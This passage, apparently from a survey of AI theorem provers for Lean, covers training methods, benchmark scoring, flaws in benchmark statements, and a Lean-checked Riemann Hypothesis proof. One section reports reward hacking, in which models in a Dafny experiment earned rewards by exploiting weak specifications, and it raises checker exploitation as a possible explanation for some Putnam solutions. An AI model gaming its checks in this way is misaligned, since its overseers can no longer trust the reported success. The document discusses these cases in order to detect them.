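Each `have` line states an intermediate claim and leaves its proof as `sorry`. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters tries to prove each claim separately. The three proofs are short and alike. The first claim is a rearrangement of (a − b)² ≥ 0, and the other two follow in the same way. The tactic `linarith` adds the three inequalities and halves the result.

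The team also turned every subgoal into two training theorems. One includes the earlier subgoals as hypotheses, so `h2` would have `h1` as a hypothesis, and the other leaves them out. These theorems are easier than the original, so more attempts succeed and give the model something to learn from.

The small prover could not prove some theorems whole, although it could prove each of their subgoals. For these theorems, the team combined the subgoal proofs into a complete proof and placed DeepSeek-V3's reasoning before it. Training on only a few hundred of these examples taught a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters, to plan in ordinary language before writing Lean. According to Ren and colleagues, the examples for a competing system, Kimina-Prover, were prepared in the opposite order. General-purpose models started from finished formal proofs and wrote the reasoning that might have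 led to them.

The team then trained the large model with GRPO. In each round, the model attempted 256 theorems 32 times each, producing 8,192 proofs for Lean to check. The team used only theorems that were challenging but within the model's reach. The model often planned one set of lemmas and then wrote a proof with a different structure, so in the early rounds the team penalized it for leaving out planned lemmas. Ren and colleagues report that the penalty made the proofs more accurate, especially for complex theorems.

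The finished model can write a proof with or without planning first. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems with planning and 73.8% without. Planning makes each attempt about nine times longer, so it is fairer to compare the modes by total tokens. Without planning, the model solved 76.7% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 780,000 tokens per problem. The 32 attempts with planning took about 216,000 tokens per problem, so planning solved more problems with fewer tokens. Part of this advantage may come from training, because only the planning mode went through reinforcement learning.

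### Repairing a rejected proof

When Lean rejects a proof, it reports where the error is and what was wrong. GRPO with rewards of 1 and 0 discards this information. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover from 2025, can use Lean's error messages to revise its proof, a process its developers call self-correction.

Revising a proof uses computing time that could have gone to a fresh attempt. In its comparisons, *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats 64 plain attempts as using about as much computing time as Goedel-Prover-V2's 32 attempts with self-correction. To show that error messages help, an experiment therefore has to compare self-correction with about twice as many plain attempts, rather than the same number.

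Some evidence suggests that repair works better when combined with subgoals. Tan varied only the program around a fixed language model, on tasks that require verified code in Lean. Direct repair solved 46.2% of a pilot set. A program that also split the task into subgoals and revised failed proofs in a separate step solved 69.2%. These percentages are consistent with solving 6 and 9 of only 13 tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On a larger benchmark, the combination solved 7 of 42 tasks that had remained unsolved.

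### Proving one lemma at a time

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's December 2025 prover, which submits one lemma at a time to Lean and so gets feedback throughout an attempt. The system stores each accepted lemma so that later parts of the proof can cite it without repeating it. If a lemma contains a mistake, the model has to redo only that lemma, not the whole proof. The model can also search Mathlib for useful theorems and run calculations in Python, using these tools up to 28 times in one attempt.

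The reward is as sparse as before, with +1 for a complete proof and −1 for anything else. The model receives extra information while it works, and learns through reinforcement learning how to use it. To keep the reward informative, the team removed problems that an initial version of the model solved more than three times or could not solve with any form of prompt.

Over more than 1,000 training steps, the success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average number of tool uses fell from about 15 to 10, and the average attempt shrank from 28,000 tokens to 17,000. Later versions of the model searched Mathlib less often while solving more problems. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned the theorems it used to look up, which is what they mean when they say it learns from experience. A model that solves 90% of its training problems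 has few failures left to learn from, so further progress probably needs harder problems.

On PutnamBench, a collection of formalised problems from the Putnam competition, the new prover by itself solved 359 of 660 problems. The previous version solved 331 with a more elaborate procedure that used 18 days of GPU time per problem. The new prover had both new tools and additional training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working lemma by lemma. Scores on a fixed subset of 200 problems kept rising while the tools stayed the same, which is better evidence that the training helped.

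In the full system, one language model writes an informal proof, a second turns it into a Lean outline, and the prover fills the gaps. The system solved 580 of the 660 problems. Lean's check alone is not enough to train the second model, because an outline can compile even when its lemmas are false or no easier to prove than the theorem. The team gave an outline a reward of +1 only if it had at least three lemmas, passed Lean's check and scored at least 0.7 from another language model that judged it. A wrong score can misdirect the outline model's training, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted, because Lean still checks the finished proof.

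### Credit for individual tactics

Kim and Yun tried to make the reward more detailed. In a rejected proof, their method finds the first tactic that causes an error. It scores each earlier tactic −0.05, and the faulty tactic and each later one −0.10. In an accepted proof, every tactic scores 1. The method subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic, which normally names the tactic.

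Suppose again that 2 of 8 proofs pass, and that one of the rejected proofs has five tactics and fails at the third. The values at the start of each tactic are:

```
tactics 1 and 2:  −0.58 + (−0.05 − 0.25)  ≈  −0.88
tactics 3 to 5:   −0.58 + (−0.10 − 0.25)  ≈  −0.93
```

The two valid tactics still receive a penalty, but a slightly smaller one. The change matters more if all eight proofs fail, because ordinary GRPO then provides no training signal. This method still assigns −0.05 to the valid tactics and −0.10 to the others, though the signal is weak and contains only penalties. Lean's check that a tactic is valid doesn't show whether it leads towards a proof, so a valid but pointless tactic gets the same score as a useful one.

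The measured gains were small. For a prover called STP, ordinary GRPO raised the miniF2F score by 1.2 points over the starting model with 64 attempts, and the combined method raised it by 2.5 points to 59.2%. The difference between the two methods is about three problems out of 244, and for a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 it was one problem. The two penalties may not be worth distinguishing, because giving both kinds of tactic the same penalty produced a higher score with 32 attempts and a lower one with 64. Scoring tactics without also rewarding complete proofs left STP at 56.8%, almost the same as the starting model. Kim and Yun conclude that tactic scores improve on rewards for complete proofs in most settings, and their results support this, but the differences are too small to settle it.

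Kim and Yun also compared time limits for checking each proof during training. Any limit can give a correct proof a reward of 0 if it is slow to check. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer. A limit of 15 seconds gave the best overall balance, and 30 seconds brought no further improvement. Kim and Yun think that discarding correct but slow proofs pushed the model towards shorter ones, which helped it on new problems.

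### Training on altered statements

Another answer to the shortage of suitable problems is to make new ones from old ones. Leang and colleagues began with about 800,000 examples whose proofs Lean had accepted, and had a language model write five variants of each statement. For 2ab ≤ a² + b², the five types could look like this:

- a simpler case, 2a ≤ a² + 1
- a generalisation, 2ab ≤ ta² + b²/t for every t > 0
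- a useful lemma, 0 ≤ (a − b)²
- one step of the proof, (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b²
- a reformulation, ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2

AlphaProof also trains on variants, but for one difficult theorem at a time, and Lean checks every proof. Pythagoras-Prover created variants of the whole collection in advance and skipped the check because it would have taken too much compute. Its prover wrote one proof for each variant, and the program kept the proof if it referred to the right statement. Lean later accepted 87.8% of a random sample of 2,000, so roughly one in eight of the proofs used for training was invalid.

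The smallest version, with 4 billion parameters, solved 86.1% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts at each, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2's largest model, which is about 167 times bigger. This is weak evidence of the value of altered statements, because the small model was also trained on problems arranged from easy to hard and on proofs written by Goedel-Prover-V2, a strong prover that did not exist when DeepSeek trained its own.

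Reinforcement learning brought only modest gains. Leang and colleagues made eight attempts at each problem and kept the problem only if between one and five succeeded, which excludes groups of attempts that provide no training signal. They believe the earlier training had left little to improve. The short run may also explain the modest gains, since they went through the problems only once, whereas ByteDance's prover was still improving after hundreds of steps.

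### When training counts the wrong successes

Pythagoras-Prover's invalid examples can make the model worse, but they cannot raise its test score, because Lean checks the test proofs. A fault in the reward or the test is more dangerous.

In Tan's Dafny experiment, models earned rewards for programs that exploited weak specifications. Tan discovered this only by analysing results that had at first looked promising, and then removed the vulnerable tasks. ByteDance's team made a similar correction when it tested its prover on problems by Erdős. Bad translations had made some of the problems trivial or simpler, and the team left the accepted proofs of those versions out of its list of solved problems.

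One result from DeepSeek deserves a similar recheck. Its smaller model solved 13 Putnam problems that the larger one could not, often with a technique that never appeared in the larger model's proofs. Ren and colleagues regard this as a skill the smaller model learned through reinforcement learning. However, a model that had learned to exploit a fault in the checking procedure could produce the same pattern. Running the 13 proofs through an independent checker would help distinguish the two explanations.

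Developers can close some loopholes before training starts. In Pythagoras-Prover's reinforcement learning stage, a proof earns a reward only if it compiles and matches the statement it was meant to prove. A prover built at Amazon Web Services goes further. It locks the statement so that the agent can change only the proof, and it runs comparator on the result.

### General-purpose models

Amazon's EasyProver uses Fable-5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, without further training (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*). An agent can test many tactics at once and can start other agents, each with its own copy of the project, to try a different strategy or prove a lemma. The hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents.

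EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 problems in the current version of PutnamBench. The larger Pythagoras-Prover, with 32 billion parameters, proved 93. Seed-Prover 1.5 had proved 580 of the 660 problems in an earlier version. By late 2026, a frontier model in a good program could therefore outperform these specialised provers by a wide margin, which is consistent with DeepMind's experience with AlphaProof Nexus.

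It is unclear from the scores how much of this is due to the model. Pythagoras-Prover made at most a few dozen separate attempts at each problem, without a team of agents. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable-5 with Lean alone, so it is unknown how much their program contributed. EasyProver's success does not make training on Lean's verdicts pointless, since Anthropic may already have trained Fable-5 this way. A small open prover is also still useful to researchers who want to change the training method and measure the effect, which they can't do with a model they only rent.

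Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that Fable-5 may also have seen informal solutions to some Putnam problems during training. They therefore created new tasks by translating programs into Lean and having a separate agent write statements about them. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements, taking at most 30 minutes on each. Other provers have not yet attempted the tasks, so the results don't show how large Fable-5's lead is on unfamiliar problems.

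## What miniF2F and Putnam scores measure

When the test set PutnamBench appeared in July 2024, the provers its developers tried together solved only one of its 640 Lean problems. By late August 2026, a commercial system had solved all 672 problems in the enlarged set. Much of this rise reflects better provers, but the later systems also used far more computation on each problem, the developers had corrected some of the problem statements, and solutions to most of the problems had been public for years.

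### The problems and what counts as solving one

The 488 school-level problems in miniF2F include questions from the American AMC and AIME contests and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Published scores usually refer to the 244 test problems, so each problem is worth 0.4 percentage points.

*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is harder than miniF2F. It consists of hand-translated problems from the Putnam competition, in which undergraduates get six problems in each of two three-hour sessions. The maximum score is 120 points, and the median is typically zero. One of the easiest Putnam problems, from 1988, is to prove that any composite number equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive whole numbers x, y and z.

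If the number is a times b, with both factors at least 2, the only idea needed is to take x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. Automatic tactics can do the rest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found this proof, but this was the only problem in the Lean set that it solved with ten attempts at each.

About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer, such as a formula, as well as a proof. Finding the answer can be the hardest part, and a theorem that states the answer removes that part. PutnamBench therefore stores the answer separately, so a prover can be given the answer or have to find it. Many miniF2F statements include the answer.

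Leang and colleagues follow the usual rules and count a problem as solved if the file compiles without errors, contains no `sorry` or other gap, and includes the target statement word for word. This check is weaker than running comparator, because a text match would accept a file that redefines the plus sign before stating the theorem.

### How the number of attempts changes a score

The standard measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which Lean accepts at least one of k attempts. If a model proves a theorem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

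```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

and the expected pass@k is the average of this over all problems. Take an invented test with three problems:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 81% | about 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 64% |
| **Expected pass@k** | **18%** | **61%** | **88%** |

The model is the same in every column. As k grows, the score depends less on how reliable the model is and more on which theorems it has any realistic chance of proving.

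Nobody knows p exactly, so developers estimate pass@k from a sample. If Lean accepts c of n attempts at a problem, the estimate for that problem is

```
1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 accepted out of 8, the estimate for k = 4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2's largest model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems (201) with 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% (217) with 8,192. It solved 16 more problems with 256 times as many attempts. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 82.0% with 8,192 attempts per problem. Comparing that score with the larger model's 82.4% without giving the number of attempts would make the two models look about equally good.

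Attempts also differ in cost, especially when a prover revises its work. When a language model generates a token, it processes all the text before it, so long histories are expensive. Leang and colleagues estimate the cost of one round as

```
m·a + a(a + 1)/2
```

where m is the number of tokens the model starts from and a is the number it writes. By their token counts, a plain attempt by Pythagoras-Prover costs about 180 million units, and an attempt by Goedel-Prover-V2 with two rounds of correction costs about 1.06 billion, nearly six times as much. This is well above the factor of two behind the paper's comparison of 64 plain attempts with 32 corrected ones. At roughly equal total cost, 1,024 plain attempts solved 88 Putnam problems and 184 corrected attempts solved 86.

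A contributor to the *Zulip Chat Archive* pointed out in January 2026 that the k in pass@k has almost no meaning for an agent that can run Lean at any time. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 can use its tools 28 times within what counts as a single attempt. Money or computing time is a better unit for such systems.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The brackets give the number of attempts or another measure of the budget. An asterisk marks a score that a company reported for its own system.

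| Date | Prover | miniF2F test | PutnamBench (Lean) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover* | 46.3% (64) | – | Xin and colleagues |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | – | 1 of 640 (10) | Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues |
| Aug 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* | 63.5% (tree search) | – | Xin and colleagues |
| Apr 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B* | 82.4% (32); 88.9% (8,192) | 22 of 672 (32); 47 (1,024) | Leang and colleagues |
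| July 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.0* | – | 331 of 660 (18 GPU-days per problem) | *Seed-Prover 1.5* |
| Aug 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 88.1% (32); 92.6% (1,024, self-correction) | 43 of 672 (32); 86 (184, self-correction) | Leang and colleagues |
| Nov 2025 | AlphaProof* | – | 56.1% of 189 (500 TPU-days per problem) | Hubert and colleagues |
| Dec 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5* | – | 359 of 660 (8 × 8, prover alone); 580 (full system) | *Seed-Prover 1.5* |
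| Dec 2025 | Aleph* | – | 637 of 672 (average $54) | Logical Intelligence |
| Jan 2026 | Aleph* | – | 668 of 672 (average $68) | Logical Intelligence |
| 2026 | Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8% (32); 93.0% (2,048) | 48 of 672 (32); 93 (2,048) | Leang and colleagues |
| 2026 | EasyProver* | – | 669 of 672 (over 300 agents on the hardest) | Ganguly and colleagues |
| Aug 2026 | Aleph* | – | 672 of 672 (average $74) | Logical Intelligence |

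All the miniF2F scores in the table come from provers whose models anyone can download, so they don't show what the strongest private systems can do.

Small differences in how papers report a result can mislead. *Seed-Prover 1.5* describes AlphaProof's 56% as a score on the full Putnam benchmark, but DeepMind's team tested it on only 189 problems. The same paper lists Goedel-Prover-V2's 86 solutions with a limit of 64 attempts, while Leang and colleagues list them with 184 attempts and self-correction.

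Logical Intelligence's prover Aleph, which is not publicly available, has the perfect score. According to the company's *Aleph prover* (2026), Aleph was first on PutnamBench's public leaderboard on 25 August 2026, the day the company submitted its results to the benchmark's team for verification. The company first let Aleph spend up to $100 on each problem, then restarted the unsolved ones with limits of $300 and $1,000, and gave the last few another $500 each. Solutions cost between 9 cents and $1,468.74 each, and $49,713.80 in total. One problem took 37,061 calls to Lean.

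Aleph's 100% is therefore the score of a system that could keep trying until almost no unsolved problems were left. This is a reasonable way to use a prover, since a user with one important theorem may gladly pay $1,000 for a proof. But the score doesn't show how often Aleph succeeds on a fixed budget, and comparing it with Pythagoras-Prover's 93 problems doesn't amount to a comparison of two models. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025) gives an idea of what general-purpose models could do with very simple programs around them. The best setup proved 213 problems in December 2025, more than twice as many as Pythagoras-Prover proved with 2,048 attempts.

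The leading open provers are almost indistinguishable on miniF2F. Leang and colleagues compared two versions of Pythagoras-Prover with two of Goedel-Prover-V2. All four solved the same 203 of the 244 test problems and failed on the same 22, so their results differed on only 19. Half of the 22 came from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Pythagoras-Prover's record of 93.0% is two problems better than Goedel-Prover-V2's 92.2% without self-correction.

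### Errors in the test problems

Mistakes in a benchmark's formal statements can distort its scores. No sound prover can prove a false statement, and if a statement is too weak, a prover may prove it without doing the intended mathematics.

*Maestro* (2026), which describes a prover that also looks for disproofs, explains one false statement in PutnamBench. Problem B3 from 2017 concerns a power series f whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. The task is to show that if f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean version ended with:

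```
f (2/3) = 3/2 → Irrational (f 1/2)
```

Lean applies a function before it divides, so `f 1/2` means f(1) divided by 2. f(1) is the sum of the coefficients, which diverges in the counterexample. Lean assigns 0 to a divergent sum, so f(1)/2 is 0, which is rational. Writing `f (1/2)` corrects the statement.

Maestro disproved 22 statements across several benchmarks, including two in PutnamBench and six in FATE-X, a set of 100 problems at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Until someone corrects those six, the highest possible score on FATE-X is 94%.

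Aleph's results depended on such corrections. Logical Intelligence reports that by January 2026 Aleph had found counterexamples to 15 PutnamBench statements. With those statements unchanged, no prover could have solved more than 657 of the 672 problems. By August there were 28 corrections, covering about 4% of the set. Aleph, which could read both the English and the Lean version of each problem, proposed the changes itself. People at the company then checked each one, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted all 28. This procedure is sensible, but changes that a prover proposes to its own test need careful review. The false statements made little difference for older systems that solved fewer than 100 problems.

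Once a prover has proved every statement in a set, none of them can be false. Maestro's two disproved problems therefore presumably came from a copy without the corrections. But a perfect score is no evidence that the remaining statements are strong enough. Failed attempts to prove a false statement draw attention to it, but a weak statement can be proved without anyone noticing the flaw. Weak statements are therefore more likely to remain in a benchmark that people have corrected mainly by trying to solve it.

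One fault in miniF2F is that some problems' English and Lean versions don't match. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found English versions with wrong answers and others with no answer, although the Lean statement gave one. The Lean versions of multiple-choice questions left out the choices and stated the right answer, so a prover only had to confirm it.

That review produced two corrected editions. v2s keeps the simplified task and changes the English to match it. v2c restores the answer choices to the Lean statement and removes the answer, so the prover must find it. Correcting a benchmark can therefore make it harder or easier, and a score means little unless the edition is stated. Leang and colleagues, for example, used a revised test set in which the Kimina-Prover team had already repaired several faulty statements.

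Even careful experts make many mistakes when formalising theorem statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements from a leading journal that people formalised and reviewed by hand. AI models then found real mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations, and in seven other cases the published theorem itself lacked a necessary assumption. The team confirmed these findings and fixed the statements before releasing them. The 22% error rate after human review suggests that any hand-made benchmark should get a similar audit, though these theorems are much harder to state than a Putnam problem.

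*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) also uses a language model for its audit. It prompts the model to check for one type of fault at a time and to flag doubtful cases for review. Such audits are much cheaper than expert reading, but they depend on how the model interprets the intended meaning of each problem.

### Memorised proofs

The kernel has no information about where a proof term came from, so it accepts a valid proof whether the model worked it out or copied it from its training data. The difference matters only to someone using the score to predict how the model will do on new theorems.

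In 2024 Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues argued that direct contamination was impossible because nobody had written formal proofs of the problems. They also withheld proofs to limit later leaks, as one of them explained in the *Zulip Chat Archive*. The argument about contamination is now out of date, since provers have solved every problem and some developers publish their proofs. It was also incomplete in 2024, because books and websites contain ordinary solutions to old Putnam problems. A model that has memorized such a solution doesn't have to find the idea, though translating it into Lean still takes skill.

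One way to look for memorisation is to change the problems. Leang and colleagues created MiniF2F-ALF by having GPT-5.5 write five variants of each miniF2F test problem, using the same types of alteration as in Pythagoras-Prover's training data, along with changes to numbers and variables. They kept the two variants that differed most, which gave 488 problems. All five models they tested scored lower on this set than on the original. Three of the results, with 32 attempts per problem, were:

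| Prover | miniF2F test | MiniF2F-ALF | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8% | 85.0% | −4.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 83.6% | −4.5 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 86.1% | 83.2% | −2.9 |

Leang and colleagues conclude that their provers are less sensitive than the others to changes in a problem's wording. This holds for the small model but not for the large one, whose score fell slightly more than Goedel-Prover-V2's. One would also expect the small model's advantage if it had trained on the same types of alteration.

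The drop is weak evidence of memorisation. Some alterations generalise the original theorem, which can make it harder, and the team confirmed only that each new statement was well formed, not that it was true. The share of problems on which all four compared provers failed rose from 9.0% to 13.9%. That 4.9-point increase is as large as any of the drops in the table, so most of the loss may come from statements that are too hard or false. A model that had only memorised proofs of the 244 theorems would probably have lost far more than five points.

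### The December 2025 Putnam exam

An exam that nobody has seen before is a cleaner test. On 6 December 2025, 4,335 students took the Putnam, and the highest individual score was 110 out of 120 (Mathematical Association of America, *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, 2026).

Axiom Math reports in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that an official proctor gave it the Putnam problems as each session began. Its system, AxiomProver, proved eight of the twelve problems in Lean by the end of the exam and the other four within days. The first eight proofs are stronger evidence because unofficial solutions to the other four problems may have been online before AxiomProver finished.

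The comparison with students is inexact even for those eight. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 185 minutes for problem A2, five minutes more than students had for all six problems in that session. The proofs are also far longer than anything a student would write. The proof of A3 has 1,333 lines and 78 theorems, and AxiomProver used 8 million tokens to produce it. According to Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, the company says it checked the proofs with SafeVerify, a volunteer-built tool.

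Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems within nine hours, compared with 88% of the problems in PutnamBench. If much of its PutnamBench score came from memory and it could solve only half of all unseen Putnam problems, it would have had about a 0.3% chance of solving 11 or more. Twelve problems are too few to distinguish a true solve rate of 88% from one of 80%, but enough to rule out that the benchmark score was mostly recall.

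Later results on the same exam are less informative. *h1* (2026) lists a score of 12 out of 12 in 789 minutes for MerLean, an agent that uses Anthropic's Opus 4.7. That model appeared in 2026, after people had published solutions online, so it may have trained on them.

 The 2026 exam takes place in December, so no system had results on it by late November.

### What newer tests add

PutnamBench no longer separates the best systems, so researchers have moved to other kinds of mathematics. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang et al., 2026) turns 778 textbook exercises in optimisation, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis into 1,000 Lean targets. Unlike most competition problems, these exercises often rely on definitions from earlier in the chapter and on elementary results that Mathlib lacks.

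With 32 attempts at each exercise, the best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 19.7% in Lean. In ordinary mathematical language, the models got between 70.0% and 83.8% right on a single attempt. A low score on this test therefore often reflects a failure to write Lean rather than to understand the mathematics. Letting GPT-5.4 respond to Lean's error messages raised its score from 11.7% to 44.0% and used about two million tokens per exercise.

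Two specialised agents did better still. On a random sample of 200 exercises, with eight hours for each, M2F solved 143 and Harmonic's Aristotle solved 125. Long and colleagues attribute over two-thirds of each agent's failures at least partly to trouble splitting up a long proof or keeping track of it. About half involved missing library results or misuse of existing ones. All these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer systems would probably score higher.

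Lean's own benchmark, lean-eval, uses theorems from research mathematics. Its problems include proving that the boundary of the Mandelbrot set has dimension 2 and proving that two n-digit whole numbers can be multiplied in time proportional to n log n. Most of the theorems have published proofs, so the test mainly measures whether a system can turn a long, difficult argument into Lean, including any background theory that Mathlib lacks. lean-eval checks proofs with comparator, which is stricter than the text match common on miniF2F.

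Scores on lean-eval have also risen quickly. On 1 June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover led Lean's leaderboard with 45 solutions, apparently out of 112 problems. On 23 November, Axiom Prover led with 264, apparently out of 304. Axiom Prover had also proved 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems by 2 October.

The ranking should be interpreted carefully because outside teams choose which solutions to submit and may use different budgets. A low position may mean only that a team tried few problems. The organisers also usually dropped problems that Aristotle could solve with a single query. This puts Aristotle at a disadvantage, as noted in Lean's introduction to the benchmark.

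The leaderboard links to public proofs where they exist, so later models can train on them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the company Vals AI avoids this by keeping the 100 problems in its ProofBench test private. Lean experts vetted the statements, but because the problems are private, outsiders can't check them for the kind of errors outsiders found in PutnamBench.

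## The Riemann Hypothesis proof and other results too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He published no paper explaining the argument. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take more than 600 days.

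The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the zeta function:

```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …
```

This sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann claimed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that if Riemann was right, the count of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

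### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Almost everything known about the discovery comes from a four-page note by Alpöge. His timeline, which Claude compiled for him, starts on 6 October. According to Head Topics, he turned to the distribution of primes on 20 October, took the decisive step on 15 November by combining several methods, and had a proof of a more general result the next day. Claude had worked on the zeta function before, and Anthropic had already published a smaller result about it that came out of an unsuccessful request to resolve the hypothesis.

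Alpöge says he set the direction and Claude supplied the crucial steps near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated root at every solution. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repetitions, so if every solution is a root m times, there are at most d/m solutions. Proving that a root repeats requires derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. Alpöge instead used a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

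Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a conflict between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. Whole numbers give a simple illustration. If a nonzero whole number N is divisible by pᵐ for every prime p in some set, it must be at least as large as the product of all those powers, so

```
sum of log p over the set  ≤  (log |N|) / m
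```

An upper bound on the size of N therefore gives an upper bound on a sum over primes. The real proof also obtains such a bound, but from far more complicated objects.

Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), explains how the rest follows. The bound is roughly √x and holds throughout intervals from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large Y. A zero with real part β above 1/2 would make the sum oscillate by about x^β, which is more than the bound allows, so there are no zeros to the right of 1/2. The zeta function's symmetry pairs each nontrivial zero s with one at 1 − s, so a zero to the left of 1/2 would imply one to the right. All nontrivial zeros must therefore have real part 1/2. According to the atlas, the upper bound is the hard part, and mathematicians understand the other steps well.

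Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and he warned that his account of them "might make zero sense". His note is therefore weak evidence that the proof is correct. Outsiders also had a commercial reason to be careful. Mint cites an Associated Press report that Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce the result, because the company was about to go public.

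### Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the certification, which uses four criteria:

1. The formal statement is correct.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that same statement.
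4. Proof checkers accept the proof.

The criteria come from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean. He published it on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, so he did not choose the criteria to suit this proof.

The statement was already in Mathlib, under the name `RiemannHypothesis`. It applies to every complex number s and consists of three conditions and a conclusion:

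| Part | Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | `riemannZeta s = 0` | s is a zero of the zeta function |
| Second condition | `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on |
| Third condition | `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1 |
| Conclusion | `s.re = 1 / 2` | the real part of s is 1/2 |

Because n starts at 0, the formula −2(n + 1) gives exactly the zeros that the hypothesis leaves out. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the point where the zeta function has no value, since a Lean function must return a value for every input. Division causes no trouble here because `s.re` is a real number, so Lean reads 1 / 2 as a real number too.

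A reader still has to know that `riemannZeta` is the right function. If it were a function with no zeros, for example, the theorem would be trivial. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the function's definition and the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis to Mathlib. The *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* accepted the paper in June 2025, 17 months before Alpöge's announcement.

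They also tested the definition by proving known facts about it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* lists the value ζ(2) = π²/6, Euler's formula for ζ(s) as a product over the primes, the symmetry between s and 1 − s, and the absence of zeros with real part 1 or more. Euler's formula is an especially strong test because only one complex-differentiable function on the plane without the point 1 can agree with that product wherever the product converges.

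Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, tested the definition another way. According to Head Topics, he used Alpöge's theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. These derivations would probably have failed if Mathlib's definition meant something else.

### Compiling 175,187 modules

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded the results of the other checks as they came in. By 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement, Sutherland had compiled all 175,187 modules without errors using Lean 4.33.1, the release that fixed the last three soundness problems of the summer.

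He also checked 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from the libraries Mathlib uses against the official copies, and they were byte-for-byte identical. This rules out a build with an altered Mathlib in which `RiemannHypothesis` means something easier to prove.

The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same 61.6-gigabyte export file, which is about ten times the size of the Mathlib export in the Lean Kernel Arena. Identical output from so many computers makes a random hardware fault very unlikely, but it does not rule out a bug in Lean.

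### Matching the theorem to the statement

To confirm that Alpöge's library proves Mathlib's own statement, community members wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, then compared the file with the library using comparator and a similar mode in con-leche.

The file contains five theorems, including the Riemann Hypothesis and the corresponding claim for all Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Mathematicians usually call this extension the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but the name can also refer to broader claims that Alpöge did not prove. According to Hindustan Times, large parts of number theory rely on assuming the generalized version. Results that need it only for Dirichlet L-functions no longer depend on an assumption.

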